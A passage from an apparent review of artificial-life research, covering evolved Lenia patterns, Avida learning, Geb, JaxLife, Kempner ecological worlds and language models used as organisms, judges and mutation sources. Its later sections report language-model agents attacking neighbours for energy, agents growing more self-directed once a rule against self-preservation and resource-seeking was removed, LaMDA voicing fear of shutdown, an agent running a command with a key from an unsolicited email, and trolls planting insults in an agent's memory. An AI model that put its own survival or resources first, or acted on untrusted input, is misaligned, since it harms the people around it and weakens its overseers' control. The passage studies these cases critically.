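Each rule $i$ has its own neighbourhood weights $K_i$, growth function $G_i$ and strength $h_i$. The full specification is 132 numbers that define the ten rules, plus a 40 × 40 patch of starting values. Obstacles sit in a separate layer of the grid, where a hand-written rule removes matter so fast that none can enter. This rule acts only at very short range, so a pattern can't detect an obstacle before touching it. Moving patterns that people had found by hand often died when they hit an obstacle.

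The algorithm that searched for tougher patterns starts with 40 random recipes and records where the matter in each ends up after 50 steps. It then repeats a cycle 120 times. In each cycle, it picks a target point, usually a little beyond the points already reached, and takes the stored recipe that came nearest. In four cycles out of five, it mutates this recipe at random. It then improves the recipe by gradient descent, calculating how a small change in each number would reduce the difference between the final grid and a disk drawn at the target, and stores the result.

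This is a *diversity search* because it tries for many different targets, and its *curriculum* is that the targets get harder. The left half of the grid is clear, while the right half holds eight round obstacles in new positions on every run. Early targets therefore require only movement, and later ones require a pattern that can survive a collision.

In the final test, Hamon and colleagues ran each moving pattern 50 times among 24 obstacles, one of them directly in its path. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, much longer than the training runs. They called a pattern a sensorimotor agent if it was still in one piece after at least 95% of the runs. Nine of the ten seeds produced at least one such pattern.

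| | Directed search | Random recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations run | about 117,000 | 117,000 |
| Moving patterns found | 486 | 30 |
| Of these, passed the obstacle test | 261 (54%) | 20 (67%) |

For the same computing effort, the directed search found 13 times as many robust patterns, an advantage of about 3.7 bits by the active-information formula. This slightly overstates the advantage, because the search builds recipes from one another, so the 261 successes aren't independent. More surprisingly, the bottom row shows that two thirds of the moving patterns found by chance also survived the obstacles, although nobody had trained them to. Thirty patterns are too few to rank the two methods, but it seems that patterns that hold together while moving can often survive a collision too.

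However, Hamon and colleagues found that patterns were more robust when the search had included obstacles, and the 91 patterns that moved fastest among obstacles all came from the directed search.

These patterns have a modest kind of touch, combined with self-repair. When an obstacle destroys part of a pattern's edge, the damage changes the averages of the cells nearby, and growth shifts to another side. To check that the damage causes the turn, the researchers deleted part of a pattern by hand, and it changed course. A ball also changes course when something hits it, but the patterns grow back the missing piece as well. Nobody has shown that they remember a collision, and Hamon and colleagues mention memory only as something that a harsher environment might require.

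The ten best patterns also withstood some conditions that were absent from training. They nearly always survived among 48 obstacles, and they kept their shape when cells updated at random times instead of all together. Fast-moving obstacles and strong noise often destroyed them.

When the researchers put several copies into one grid, some kept apart instead of merging, some travelled together, and some collisions produced a third pattern. The search had trained patterns only in isolation, so it did not directly select for these interactions. Hamon and colleagues suspect, however, that the copies stay separate because the search penalised matter that spread too far. This would favour rules that suppress surplus matter, including a neighbour's. If they are right, a human criterion shaped this behaviour too.

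The third pattern looks like offspring, but it can't start evolution by natural selection. The same 132 numbers set the rules for every pattern in a grid, so a new pattern can't inherit different ones. Plantec and colleagues' version of Lenia removes this difficulty by letting patterns carry their own settings. Hamon and colleagues describe that version as a promising step towards worlds in which patterns compete, and they leave open the question of evolution without an outside algorithm. Their own experiment used a directed search towards destinations the patterns didn't control. It shows that ten local rules are enough for a body that reacts and repairs itself, but not that selection for survival would find those rules.

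In the 2024 preprint, the 486 patterns are "moving agents" selected by an "empirical agency filter". In the 2025 journal article, the same 486 are "moving stable solitons" selected by a soliton filter. A soliton is a compact pattern that keeps its shape as it travels. The later wording is better because the filter checks only that matter stays in one lump. But from the same data, a reader of the preprint would have counted nearly twice as many agents as a reader of the article.

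### How learning evolved on a trail

Learning is a lasting change in how an individual reacts, caused by its experience. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Cognition*, Pontes (2021) describes how he and four colleagues evolved learning in Avida. Each program lived alone on a grid with a winding trail of nutrients, and it could read a number in the cell it occupied. A 0 always meant that the trail went straight on, and −1 always meant that the program had stepped off it. For left and right turns, Avida drew two new numbers between 1 and 100 at every birth and kept them for that program's lifetime, so no program could inherit the knowledge of which number meant left and which meant right.

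The ancestor program contained only blanks and an instruction for reproducing. Mutation could add instructions for reading the current cell, turning 45 degrees and stepping forwards or backwards. A program's score was the number of new nutrient cells it visited minus the number of visits it made to empty cells, all divided by the length of the trail. A higher score made the program's offspring run faster, but the program had no access to the score.

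Pontes and his colleagues examined more than 300 of the evolved populations and sorted the behaviour into five strategies and their mixtures. Three of them could follow a whole trail:

| Strategy | What the program does at a turn | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Error recovery | Always tries the same side first, and backs up if that leads off the trail | 78–84% |
| Imprinting | Learns once which number means which side, and never revises it | 97–99% |
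| Relearning | Learns the same way, but revises whenever a number misleads it | 95–97% on trails where the numbers swap |

Learning rarely evolved. In the first experiment, 150 populations evolved on trails that began predictably, for instance with a first turn that was always to the right. In 54 of them, the most common program could finish the trail. Eleven of those programs did so by imprinting, and the other 43 relied on error recovery, either alone or as part of a mixture.

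Another 50 populations evolved on trails whose first turns were unpredictable. Learning would have been just as useful there, and the same instructions were available, but none of the 50 evolved a program that got past the first turn. Pontes explains that a predictable start rewards simple habits, such as moving repeatedly, reading the cell and stepping back from an empty one, and that learning evolves out of those habits. On the unpredictable trails the habits gave no advantage, so they never accumulated. The results are strong evidence for this explanation of navigation, which evolved in 54 of the other 150 populations and none of these 50. They are less decisive for learning alone, which evolved in only 11 of the 200 populations. If those 11 were distributed at random, none would fall among these 50 about 4% of the time.

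A second experiment swapped the two turn numbers late in the trail, so a program that kept using their original meanings would make wrong turns. Of 900 populations, 18 evolved some ability to learn the new meanings. In ten of these, programs could keep relearning however often the numbers changed, even though their ancestors had met only one swap in a lifetime. They also coped when the researchers replaced both numbers with new ones. This is good evidence that the programs had evolved a way of learning rather than just a response to one trail.

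These programs also seem to pass Kenton and colleagues' test as individuals, whereas the forager with a fixed rule could pass only together with its lineage. When the numbers swap, turning right at a 62 no longer leads to food, and a relearning program changes its response within its own lifetime.

To see how learning arose, the researchers reconstructed the ancestry of 21 learning populations. In every one, programs evolved first to move, then to sense, then to navigate by reflex, and finally to learn. Learning always appeared within a single generation. In one lineage, a mutation changed the order in which instructions ran, so that after recovering from an error, the program stored the number that had led to the error. Its score rose from 81% to 98%. The code for storing a number had been in its ancestors for many generations without doing anything useful.

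Few populations took this step because error recovery already earned about 80%, and a shorter program that makes more mistakes can outbreed a longer one that runs slowly. Memory capacity wasn't the obstacle, since cutting the available memory from 26 numbers to 2, enough for the task, didn't hold learning back.

The researchers contributed a great deal to the result. They wrote the score, made sensing the current cell a single instruction, and set up a world in which the codes change between lifetimes but not within them, which theory says learning requires. They thus specified a problem that learning solves, but they didn't write an instruction for learning or reward it directly. Selection assembled the learning algorithms, and Pontes stresses that each consists of many ordinary instructions in the right order.

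Pontes also claims that the programs evolved a value system, an innate sense of whether things are going well or badly. They did evolve to treat −1 as a reason to turn back. But the designers built that signal into the world and always used it to mark failure. Without such a reliable signal, a program would have nothing to learn from.

His later work with simulated bacteria suggests that even simple regulation isn't inevitable. In a platform called Elfa, cells contain molecules whose levels track light, energy reserves, starvation and chemical stress. Most populations ignored these signals and evolved to run their genes at a faster, constant rate. Some evolved genes that respond to the signals, which matched the cells' activity to the daily cycle of light and let them replicate faster than any population without regulation.

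### Creatures that live or die without a score

The Avida programs evolved under a score that people had written. In the late 1990s, Channon and Damper argued in *The Evolutionary Emergence of Socially Intelligent Agents* that this approach can't lead to general intelligence, because a score selects only for what it describes, and nobody understands intelligence well enough to describe it. They thought anything truly new must come from individuals affecting one another's survival. They therefore wanted other creatures to be the changing part of the environment, so that each improvement in one group would create a new problem for another.

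This argument holds better for the goals creatures evolve than for the abilities they use to reach them. A score for following trails can't produce creatures with a different goal, but it did produce learning, which the score didn't explicitly reward. A score also doesn't prevent new problems from arising between individuals. The argument's remaining point is that a population under a fixed score is under less pressure to keep evolving once it scores well, as happened in the many Avida populations that stopped at error recovery.

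Channon and Damper built a world called Geb to put the idea into practice. It is a 20 × 20 grid whose opposite edges join, and each square holds at most one creature. Each creature has a string of bits containing rules for growing its neural network, so mutations can add or remove neurons. A creature can mate with or kill the one in front of it, turn either way or move forward. Its network takes input from the network outputs of creatures within two squares. A creature dies only when another kills it or a newborn takes its place, and no rule removes creatures for being old or unfit.

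Channon and Damper report that in every run, the first creatures to dominate turned in circles while trying to mate and kill at once. They used signals from their neighbours to keep turning. An attacker had to time its approach exactly. Because the creatures mated just before they killed, a child usually appeared on the far side of the victim, out of danger. Other creatures then evolved that turned to face the circling ones and held their direction while attacking.

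The circling creatures respond to others, although nobody scored them for it. It is more doubtful whether this is rudimentary social intelligence, as Channon and Damper call it, because the mutual signalling may only be a network running faster when it receives more input. Channon and Damper identified the behaviour by watching the display and inspecting individual networks, and they admit that whatever evolved after the attackers was too difficult to analyse.

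They also concede that the fixed list of actions limits what can evolve. Fighting appeared in Geb because it was one of five things a creature could do. The original creatures already had a three-neuron network that made them try to mate, so people supplied the drive to reproduce too. Channon and Damper excluded learning during a creature's lifetime so that it could not explain the results. Geb therefore provides evidence about sensing and competition without a score, but not about learning.

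### Farming and talking in JaxLife

In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) aim to reproduce the conditions that led to human culture. They call their view of evolution "anthropocentric" and make no attempt to keep human concepts out. Creatures in JaxLife can eat, move, reproduce, send messages and make the ground more fertile. Their messages can also program robots, which share their world but don't evolve. Each creature's network includes an LSTM, a standard component that carries information from one moment to the next. The network's weights don't change during a creature's lifetime. There is no fitness function. Creatures need energy to live, and those that collect enough can make mutated copies of themselves.

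Lu and colleagues report rudimentary agriculture, tool use and communication among 128 creatures and 32 robots. The evidence for agriculture is a series of maps. The creatures gathered along diagonal stripes, the ground there became more productive, and the population's energy use rose sharply. Later the stripes broke up and energy use fell. The evidence for tool use is that the robots were also improving the ground along the same stripes during the productive period.

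The fertility did increase, and no score rewarded it. But improving the ground was one of the built-in actions, and a creature can perform all its actions at once. If its network always produces a strong output for that action, the creature will fertilise the ground wherever it goes, even if this has no connection to the food it later eats. Calling this farming would require evidence that creatures fertilise more where they are going to eat, or that they lose energy when the researchers disable the action. The robots' behaviour is similarly hard to interpret. A message from a creature rewrites the program of any robot that receives it, whatever the reason for the message, and one of the robots' basic instructions is to copy what they receive. The robots could therefore end up doing what nearby creatures do as a by-product of messages sent for no purpose.

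To look for communication, Lu and colleagues measured how much a creature's actions would change if the messages it received changed slightly. This sensitivity rose over the course of the simulation. Sensitivity shows that messages affect behaviour, but not that they carry useful information. It might rise even without selection, because every birth adds random noise to the network's weights, which tends to make the weights larger and the network more sensitive to all its inputs. Simulating a population in which chance alone decides who reproduces would show how large this effect is. In a larger world with 256 creatures, the sensitivity stayed close to zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that these creatures had learned to ignore the many unreliable senders.

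They leave the most direct test, switching communication off, to future work, and they warn that results "can vary wildly" with the starting conditions. The best-supported finding is that creatures in nearly every setting soon evolved to eat almost constantly. This is clear evidence of selection, but a network needs no senses or memory to do it.

### Evolution in a world of 60,000 creatures

Researchers at Harvard's Kempner Institute have run much better controlled experiments of this kind. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) simulated worlds of up to 1,024 × 1,024 squares with more than 60,000 creatures, each with a neural network of roughly 10,000 to 25,000 weights. The creatures are not scored or trained. A creature needs water and energy to stay alive, and it needs biomass, the material of its body, to make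 a child. The child receives a copy of its parent's network with a little random noise added to the weights. When a creature dies, everything it carried returns to the square where it stood.

The researchers could choose which senses the creatures had. Every creature could sense its own reserves and the resources in its own square. Some also had a compass that showed which way they were facing, and some could see the 7 × 7 squares around them.

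One set of experiments took place on a beach, with water on one side and dry land on the other. In a typical run without the compass, the creatures that started on land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Occasionally one wandered ashore, failed to find its way back and died, leaving its biomass on land. This moved nearly all the biomass onto land over 125,000 steps, so the creatures in the water had nothing left to build children from. The last one died after about 185,000 steps.

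With the compass, the same drain began, but after about 150,000 steps some creatures started to walk inland, eat the remains of the dead and return to the water. Within another 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population survived to the end of the run, at two million steps. Bejjani and colleagues call this behaviour mining and count it as present when the free biomass on land falls at least 10% below its peak. In the largest world, mining evolved in all four runs with a compass and in one of four without. The food inland came from the creatures' own deaths, so this is a good example of a problem that arose within the simulation rather than one set as a test.

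The networks have no memory, but a creature can probably make a round trip by using its bodily reserves as a record. If it can sense them, it needs only a rule such as "walk east when short of biomass and west when short of water", because the amount it has drunk and eaten indicates which half of the trip it is on. Results on other terrains fit this explanation. At 512 × 512 squares, mining evolved in all four compass runs on an island and on an isthmus, where walking due east or due west always leads to water. It evolved in only two of four runs around a lake and three of four beside a channel. Bejjani and colleagues point out that no such easy rule works on those two terrains.

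These comparisons show that a population with a compass evolves differently from one without. They don't show that the evolved creatures use the compass, though it would be strange if they didn't. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method suggests testing this directly by making the compass point in random directions in a population that already mines, then counting how many creatures still get home.

Vision had a similar effect. In an all-water world where creatures could kill those in front of them, the ones that could see moved less and ate more, and their populations were larger and steadier. They attacked less often than the blind ones, but about 75% of their attacks killed something. Bejjani and colleagues interpret this as specialised predation. But blind creatures sometimes had equally high kill rates because they bunched together, which made their attacks likely to hit. The researchers acknowledge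 that this makes the cause difficult to establish. Kills per attack also don't show whether the killer ate its victim or only removed a competitor for food.

The size of the world also mattered. Small populations died out more often, and mining evolved less reliably in them. (According to one sentence in the paper, small worlds favour mining, but all its other results suggest the opposite.) In *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says the likely reason is that an early accident is less likely to wipe out a large population, so useful behaviour has time to establish itself. Averages over more creatures also fluctuate less for purely statistical reasons, so Bejjani and colleagues ran additional experiments to check that this wasn't the whole explanation. In other experiments, they varied the mutation rate, the starting population,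 the resource rules, the network, the range of vision and the strength of attacks to see how far the behaviour depended on those settings.

The selection here is endogenous, which is a real advance on a fitness score written by people, but the substrate is still full of human choices. The compass, the eye and the attack are all concepts borrowed from animals, and each is built in complete. The researchers did well to remove some of them and run the world again, so a reader can see how much each of those contributes to the result.

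### More neurons and the same behaviour

A larger internal network is not necessarily a sign of agency, since creatures with networks of very different sizes may behave alike. The developer of Genesis, the platform that runs without a fitness function, described such a case in self-published, unreviewed posts in 2026. The creatures' networks had about 52 internal nodes after some 2,000 generations in a world with fixed physics, and about 467 in a world whose physics mutated alongside the creatures. Yet the creatures in both worlds behaved the same way, secreting, waiting and moving.

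In a control where the software for changing the world was running but couldn't change anything, the networks stayed small, which suggests that the growth was more than a simple accident. But the posts describe a single seed, and the developer's repeat run used the same seed, so it was almost certain to give the same answer. The posts also describe the larger networks as 38 times as complex, although 467 is about nine times 52. The most likely explanation, which the developer takes seriously, is bloat, meaning that mutations add parts faster than selection removes them.

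Even if other seeds gave the same result, a larger network wouldn't make a creature more of an agent. The forager that carries a thousand bits about the colour of the sky also stores a lot of information, none of which helps it survive. One could delete the extra 415 nodes and see whether the creatures behave or survive differently, as Lenski and colleagues did with the instructions behind EQU. The claim that behaviour is identical also needs a finer measure. Creatures in this world can only secrete, idle or move, so almost any of them would fit the description.

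### Which properties recur?

These worlds differ in what people supplied and in how individuals left descendants, so a property that appears in several is less likely to depend on one designer's choices.

| World | Main things people supplied | What favoured some individuals or recipes | What appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenia search | Obstacles, target points | An outside algorithm | Bodies that react to contact and repair themselves |
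| Avida trail | A sensor, movements, a trail | A score for following the trail | Reflexes, and occasionally learning |
| Geb | Five actions, input from neighbours | Killing and mating | Circling, and turning to face rivals |
| JaxLife | Eating, messages, robots, memory | Collecting energy | Constant eating, and shared stripes of fertile ground |
| Kempner worlds | A compass, sight, eating, attacking | Collecting resources | Round trips for food, and foraging by sight |

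Behaviour that depends on present surroundings is the most widespread property. It appears in rules that blend numbers on a grid, in short programs and in neural networks, both with and without a written score. In every world except Lenia, the designers had built a channel from the surroundings to the individual, and evolution only had to connect it to an action. In Lenia, an obstacle affects a pattern's body directly. The 20 robust patterns among the random recipes show that nobody had to aim for this reaction, but those patterns didn't evolve, and people wrote the test that picked them out. None of these experiments has both unprogrammed selection and a sense that the designers didn't supply.

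Some creatures in both Geb and Tierra also evolved to exploit others. Geb's attackers took advantage of the habits of the circling creatures, and Tierra's parasites used their neighbours' copying code. Tierra is the stronger case because it had no instruction for parasitism, while Geb had one for killing.

Self-repair appears only in Lenia, probably because bodies can fall apart only there. An Avida program can't fall apart, and a Kempner creature recovers its health automatically if it has enough energy and water. Repair would not have helped either of them survive, so we can't conclude much from its absence about what evolution can do.

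The same caution applies to memory and learning, for which there is good evidence only in Avida. The Kempner networks have no memory, and the sea never moves, so a creature could inherit the way home without having to learn it. JaxLife's creatures have memory because their designers installed it, and nobody tested whether they use it. The most informative failure is on Avida's unpredictable trails. Learning was possible there and would have been well rewarded, but 50 populations didn't evolve it because the simpler behaviour that had to come first brought no reward.

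## What happens when models trained on human data take part?

Most Avida populations never evolved learning, even where it would have helped. A language model on the same kind of trail wouldn't need to evolve it, because it has already learned about food, danger and navigation from human writing.

Artificial-life experiments have used foundation models to act as organisms, score simulated worlds, and generate mutations. The influence of human data is easiest to see when the model is the organism.

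### Language models as organisms

Masumori and Ikegami's poison-zone test was part of a larger study. They adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid, and had language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google control the agents. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 from a food source, and can use 150 to reproduce. It dies when its energy runs out. It can also share energy with a neighbour, or attack the neighbour and take its energy. The researchers did not instruct the agents to survive or reproduce.

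When food was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced, and their numbers grew exponentially over 200 steps. This growth wasn't evolution, because selection had no inherited differences in decision-making to act on. Every offspring ran on the same model with the same basic instructions.

In a harsher test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Masumori and Ikegami ran it with their default instructions and again with one added sentence: "You are a player in a simulation game." Their averages and standard deviations fit six trials per condition, which would convert their percentages to these counts:

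| Model | Attacked (of 6) | Attacked, with "game" sentence | Shared (of 6) | Shared, with "game" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All eight models faced the same world, yet GPT-4o usually attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared. Scarcity alone can't explain that difference, which most likely comes from how their makers trained them.

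GPT-4o's aggression mostly disappeared when Masumori and Ikegami called the situation a game, although the energy, rules and consequences stayed the same. They suggest this is a sign that the aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct. But if one sentence was enough to stop most of the attacks, the agents were responding to the description of their situation, which they can interpret only through what they learned from human text. The drop itself is also uncertain, because with six trials per version, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time.

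The description also used human concepts, including the words "die" and "attack and kill", and it asked the agents for their "thoughts and feelings". Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack", so the result probably doesn't depend on the word "kill". A stricter check would replace every loaded word with a meaningless label, so that "attack" became "action 4" and "energy" became "quantity Q". This wouldn't affect the creatures in the Kempner worlds, whose networks take in and put out only numbers. If it changed a language model's behaviour, the words must have been influencing it. Researchers could also try removing ideas about survival from the training text, though that would be much harder.

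*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar simulation and attributes all of its agents' cooperation, aggression and hoarding to what the language model had already learned. Attacks made up 9–14% of actions under moderate pressure to survive and disappeared when every agent survived but only some could reproduce. The paper compares this to sexual selection in animals, but by its own account the restraint came from the pretrained model and didn't evolve over generations.

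The same paper calls training data a kind of "genetic memory". The comparison partly holds because text and DNA can both carry the results of past selection into a new individual. But an animal inherits its DNA from ancestors that survived and reproduced with it, and a language model has no such ancestors.

### Agents with real money

Two projects have moved language-model agents out of simulated grids and onto the internet. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes Spore.fun, which a team at the company Phala Network launched in December 2024. Each agent issues its own cryptocurrency token, promotes it on the social network X and pays for its computing from the proceeds. An agent reproduces if its token reaches a total value of $500,000, and shuts itself down if the token doesn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days. Offspring inherit their parent's settings with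 random changes, for instance to how often they post.

This design allows for evolution by natural selection, but the four generations after the original agent contained only 2, 6, 4 and 1 agents. By May 2025, only the original was still alive. Thirteen descendants are too few to show that selection favoured any setting. Hu and Rong suggest that public hype may have mattered more than the agents' coded rules, and they don't claim to have seen open-ended evolution.

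Humans influenced much of this experiment. All the agents used the same language model, and human traders' attention largely determined which tokens rose in value and therefore which agents reproduced. Automated traders also bought up new tokens as soon as they appeared, which wiped out an early generation. The developers wrote better defences for later launches, so the improvement was engineering more than evolution, although Hu and Rong compare it to an arms race between predators and prey.

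Two of the offspring, Adam and Eve, had identical code, but Adam came to reject the idea of people helping to design its children, while Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attribute the split to the different conversations stored in each agent's memory and to randomness in the language model's output, and deny that it shows intent.

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) studied persistence instead of reproduction. The researchers ran six agents on the internet for about twelve weeks. Each agent started with $600 and had to pay for its own computing, and running out of money counted as death. None earned enough to keep going, so the researchers introduced a basic income of $15 a day. The first outside income was $5, from a stranger who bought one agent's book of essays. Since the agents didn't reproduce and the basic income kept them running, selection played no part in what they did.

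The agents' software included an instruction not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. In late April, Masumori and colleagues deleted that instruction and told the agents they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The agents' self-initiated activity then rose steeply. The old instruction may have been suppressing a tendency the models already had, or the new description may have prompted them to act like artificial life. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of emergence from those of the new wording.

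### An image model as the judge

A foundation model can also shape an experiment without ever entering the simulated world. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, introduced a method called ASAL, which they developed at the AI company Sakana AI, MIT and other institutions. It looks for a simulation that matches a phrase, such as "a caterpillar", in five steps:

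1. The researchers choose a family of simulations, such as Lenia, whose members differ only in a list of numbers, $\theta$.
2. The computer runs one member for $T$ steps and draws the result as an image, $RS^T(\theta)$.
3. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the internet, converts the image into a list of numbers and the phrase into another list of the same length. Because of its training, images and captions that belong together get similar lists.
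4. The computer multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The total is the score.
5. An optimisation algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to raise the score, and the process repeats.

In symbols, the search looks for

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_T\Big[\big\langle \mathrm{CLIP}_{\text{img}}(RS^T(\theta)),\ \mathrm{CLIP}_{\text{txt}}(\text{phrase}_T) \big\rangle\Big],$$

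where the average over $T$ allows the researchers to give different phrases for different moments.

A Lenia pattern found in this way runs without CLIP, and its rule contains no captions or photographs. Its selection still depended on human data, because the search chose the final values of $\theta$ for their high scores from CLIP, which was trained on human captions.

How much human preference can influence the result depends on the search. In one experiment, the researchers scored all 262,144 rules of the same form as the Game of Life. Choosing one of them can convey at most 18 bits of information about human preferences. Their Lenia simulations have 3,117 adjustable numbers, so repeated adjustments can convey far more.

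CLIP also scores only what a world looks like. Sakana AI lists "a self-replicating pattern" among the phrases it used to find Lenia worlds. In these searches, CLIP compared the phrase with a single image from the end of the run, which can't show whether anything copied itself. A pattern can score well by resembling pictures with such captions. Knierim and colleagues' replicator test provides much stronger evidence of copying, because it follows the copies for five generations.

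ASAL can also search without a phrase for worlds that keep looking new. It compares each image with every earlier one from the same run and favours worlds in which even the closest match is poor. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5% of the 262,144 rules by this measure. This could mean that people chose an unusually rich rule to study, or that the ranking reflects human tastes because the model was trained on human pictures. Kumar and colleagues describe the model as a proxy for a human observer.

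They also tested how much the choice of model matters when the goal is a varied collection of worlds. They replaced CLIP with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions, and then with a simple comparison of pixels. CLIP seemed slightly better than DINOv2 at matching what people regard as diverse, and both were clearly better than pixels. The test did not show which of the three finds the most variety.

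*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (Baid, Erlebach and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to choose the goals too. Google's Gemma-3 receives a video of the current Lenia world and proposes the next target phrase. People still chose the first phrase ("a pepperoni pizza" was one of nine starting phrases) and asked Gemma-3 for "interesting lifelike behaviour". In a run that began with "a flower", Gemma-3 proposed "fragment" in each of the last four rounds.

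When the search targeted only the newest phrase, the worlds' novelty score rose by 0.009 on average, from a base of about 0.05. When it targeted all the phrases so far, the score didn't measurably rise. Baid and colleagues calculated the score with CLIP, which had also guided the search, so it isn't an independent check. Using a vision-language model to check measures of emotion in evolved patterns raises a similar problem.

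### Language models as the source of mutations

Biologists would call Avida's random copying errors *blind* variation, meaning that a mutation is no more likely to happen because it would be useful. This makes it easier to credit selection with any improvement that follows. A language model asked to improve a program doesn't produce blind variation. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) describes its mutations as "learned proposal operators".

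*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model in this way to evolve programs for Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more programs share a memory of 8,000 cells, and the goal of each is to keep running while making the others crash. At every time step the survivors share a fixed reward, so a program scores best by surviving longer and eliminating its rivals. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the new programs and the mutations. The researchers gave it a manual for the game's language and example programs. For each mutation, they gave it an existing program and asked for changes that could improve its performance.

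A single program that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of 294 human-written opponents on average. Against 22% of the opponents, at least one of eight such programs won. Specialists, each evolved against a different opponent, together beat 89%. Selection seems to contribute much of this gain, but some may come from having more attempts, because each specialist came from a search of 1,000 steps. Comparing evolution with the best of 1,000 unevolved programs would separate the two effects.

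In another experiment, each new program also had to beat its predecessors. Across 96 runs with different starting programs, the programs' behaviour became more similar from round to round, while their code stayed as varied as before. *Digital Red Queen* compares this to convergent evolution, such as the separate origins of eyes in mammals and insects. But all 96 runs used the same language model and the same manual, so the model's tendencies might also have contributed to the similarity. The varied code counts somewhat against this explanation, since shared tendencies should make the code more alike too. Repeating the runs with random mutation would be a good test. The researchers note that this is possible, but that most random changes break a program and a language model's prior knowledge can speed up the search by orders of magnitude.

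This system is still blind in some ways. The model's output is partly random, and the researchers didn't give it the battle results, so it couldn't target a particular opponent's weakness. But it had general knowledge about which changes tend to improve programs, so selection was choosing among educated guesses.

Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, examined what such a model does without selection. They gave it a small program for steering an agent around a grid, asked for a mutation, accepted any valid result and repeated this to form chains of 300 mutations. They compared the programs by structure, ignoring details such as whether the agent turned left or right. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to an earlier structure, leaving at most about 21 new structures in 300 steps. Many chains got stuck in short loops. Changing the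 model or the wording of the request affected how quickly the chains converged but didn't prevent it. When Gurkan and colleagues instead replaced random branches of the program with randomly generated ones, as older methods do, the chains didn't converge in a comparable way.

If a language model writes the mutations and the population fills with programs that avoid hazards, the cause may be the language model's tendency to write such programs rather than selection. A suitable null model would keep the same language model and the same requests but choose the parents at random.

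Search guided by a language model seems to explore different kinds of solution from search by blind mutation, rather than simply finding the same ones faster. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) compared the two methods on the design of codes that protect quantum computers from errors. A plain genetic algorithm found codes with 47% more total capacity after testing 14,000 candidates, compared with 213,000 for the language-model search. The language-model search found codes that gave better protection, although the plain algorithm had received no feedback on protection.

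### Code written by an AI assistant

A language model can also influence an experiment where it has no visible role, if researchers use an AI assistant to write the simulation or analyse the results. This is an inference, not a published finding, but the practice is realistic. Kumar and colleagues proposed in their ASAL paper that language models could write the code for new substrates, and OpenLife included a seventh agent to apply code changes under human supervision.

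A coding assistant asked to write an artificial-life world would probably include food, energy and death, because so many published worlds have them. A human programmer might well do the same, so the assistant doesn't bring in a new kind of concept. But its choices are easier to overlook, because a researcher who accepts several hundred lines of working code may not notice a threshold set somewhere in them. Two teams that use the same assistant could also end up with the same defaults without realising it, which would make any agreement between their results less convincing.

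Analysis code written by an AI assistant may be the greater risk. If the assistant is asked to look for memory in a set of runs, it could choose a measure and a cut-off under which some runs count as showing memory. The results would look objective because the simulation itself contained no human data.

### Questions these systems can answer

Human training data contaminates an experiment only if the aim is to learn what selection can produce without it. People already give language-model agents budgets and jobs, so how these agents change under selection also matters. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) studies such agents, and their human training is part of what it studies. The agents answer arithmetic problems for money. New agents replace bankrupt ones, and their instructions are mutated versions of a profitable agent's. In a neutral version, the simulation chooses at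 random both the two agents to remove and the parents of their replacements. Comparing the versions shows what effect the market has beyond mutation and chance.

The internet projects also revealed weaknesses that a closed simulation would probably have missed. Trolls repeated an insult until a Spore.fun agent stored it in memory and began to echo it. An OpenLife agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. These findings are useful for understanding agents that people might deploy, wherever the agents' behaviour came from.

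ASAL's main advantage is that it can find worlds a person would miss. A set of 262,144 cellular automata is too large for a person to watch, and Sakana AI says the most compelling artificial worlds took months or years to design by hand. If ASAL found a rule under which patterns repair themselves, anyone could run that rule without CLIP, cut a piece out of a pattern and see whether it grew back. Using human data in the search wouldn't weaken the evidence that such a rule exists, but it would weaken any claim about how common such rules are, because the search favours worlds that CLIP scores highly and may pass over the rest.

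## Can a language model be tested by removing concepts from its training data?

Replacing "attack" with a meaningless label hides the concept from a language model for one conversation, but the model has still learned it from human writing. A more thorough approach is to remove the concept from the text before training. This idea was first developed in work on consciousness, where learned language causes the most trouble. Researchers can check whether a program remembers a trail by watching it follow one, but to find out whether something has experiences, they rely mostly on what it says, and a language model has been trained on countless human descriptions of experience.

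*Who Put the I in AI* (Šekrst, 2026) describes conversations with LaMDA, Google's dialogue model, that a Google engineer published in June 2022. In them, LaMDA produced statements that it had a deep fear of being switched off. Either a conscious machine or an unconscious one trained on stories about conscious machines might produce such statements.

### Keeping a machine ignorant of minds

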